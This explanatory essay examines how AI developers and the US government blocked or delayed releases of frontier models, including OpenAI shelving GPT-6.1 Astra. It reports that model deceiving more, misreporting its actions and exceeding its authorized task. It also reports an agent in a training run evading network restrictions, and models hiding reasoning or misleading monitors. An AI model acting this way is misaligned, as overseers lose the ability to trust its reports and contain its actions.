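In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and sometimes went beyond its authorized task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

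The model had improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persistent without also making it ignore limits.

This looks like the developer-only case in the running example, where a flag stops the release. OpenAI could act on its results without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell how strict its standard was or whether a competitor's model would have met it.

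The explanation is easier to believe because OpenAI gave up a planned product and embarrassed itself the day before its annual developer conference. But other pressures may have contributed. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run had got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI then paused much of its work on its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model was involved, so the incident was not direct evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could still have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk.

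The decision also seems less final than "shelved" suggests, because OpenAI had blocked one version and could still approve a later one. It planned to study what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that the release was delayed while developers brought the model up to the company's internal standards.

### Employees who hold evidence but no veto

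In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release the most powerful models they were using internally. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some thought the companies should keep future models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new ones (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

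The employees described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If their account is accurate, they had seen evidence that matters to a release decision but could not stop the release themselves. Speaking to a journalist can bring such evidence to people with more power. After the report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*).

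Outsiders cannot check the claims, however, because the companies keep details of unreleased models secret. Two dozen sources show that the concern exists, but a reporter looking for worried employees will hear less from those who are not worried. The sources also disagreed about whether the companies could fix the problems.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a model even to its own disadvantage, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A veto over release does not address the risk from models kept internal. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that the Axios report linked unreleased models to the attack on Hugging Face.

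One option under consideration was to offer the strongest models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses. That might reduce misuse by the public, but it would not prevent accidents inside the company.

### What four cases can show

The table sets out the main answers for each decision.

| Decision | Who could block | Without agreement | Who held the main evidence | What outsiders learned | What came before the change |
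|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic; the White House informally | About 50 organisations keep access | Anthropic and security agencies | The government's general objections | A new list of 111 organisations |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic; the Commerce Department from 12 June | In use at first, then offline | Amazon, Anthropic and government testers | A general account of the bypass | Approved users, a new classifier and promises |
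| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI; the White House informally | A small group of partners keeps access | OpenAI and CAISI | Some of OpenAI's test results | CAISI tests and "many changes" |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model stays unreleased | OpenAI | A general account of the failures | Poor results in internal tests |

The last column lists what came before each change, not necessarily what caused it. New evidence, new terms and private talks came so close together in the three cases involving the government that the public record is not enough to separate their effects.

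Four cases can still show what is possible. The government can delay a release by request, or force a model offline within hours by using a power designed for another purpose. A developer can satisfy government testers before a launch and still have to take the model offline three days later. A developer can also stop its own release because of results that nobody outside the company has seen.

These four cases cannot show how often any of this happens, because we only know about them through announcements or leaks. The table would not include a model that a developer quietly changed after an official objected in private, or one that passed every review without a dispute. All four cases also involve the same two companies and took place within about six months under one administration. Three of them mainly concern hacking, so they are a poor guide to how a regulator would handle a model that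 might help someone make a pathogen.

They also cannot show whether the decisions were right. Nobody knows what people would have done with Fable 5 during the 18 days of controls, or how many attacks defenders could have prevented with it. A model that stays offline causes no public harm whether or not it was dangerous, so the absence of harm does not show that a veto was correct.

Even after the event, disclosing Amazon's full report, CAISI's dated results and a list of OpenAI's changes would let outsiders check whether officials changed their position when the evidence arrived or when the companies improved their offers. Some of these records might be too useful to attackers to publish, but a congressional committee or an independent reviewer could examine them in private.
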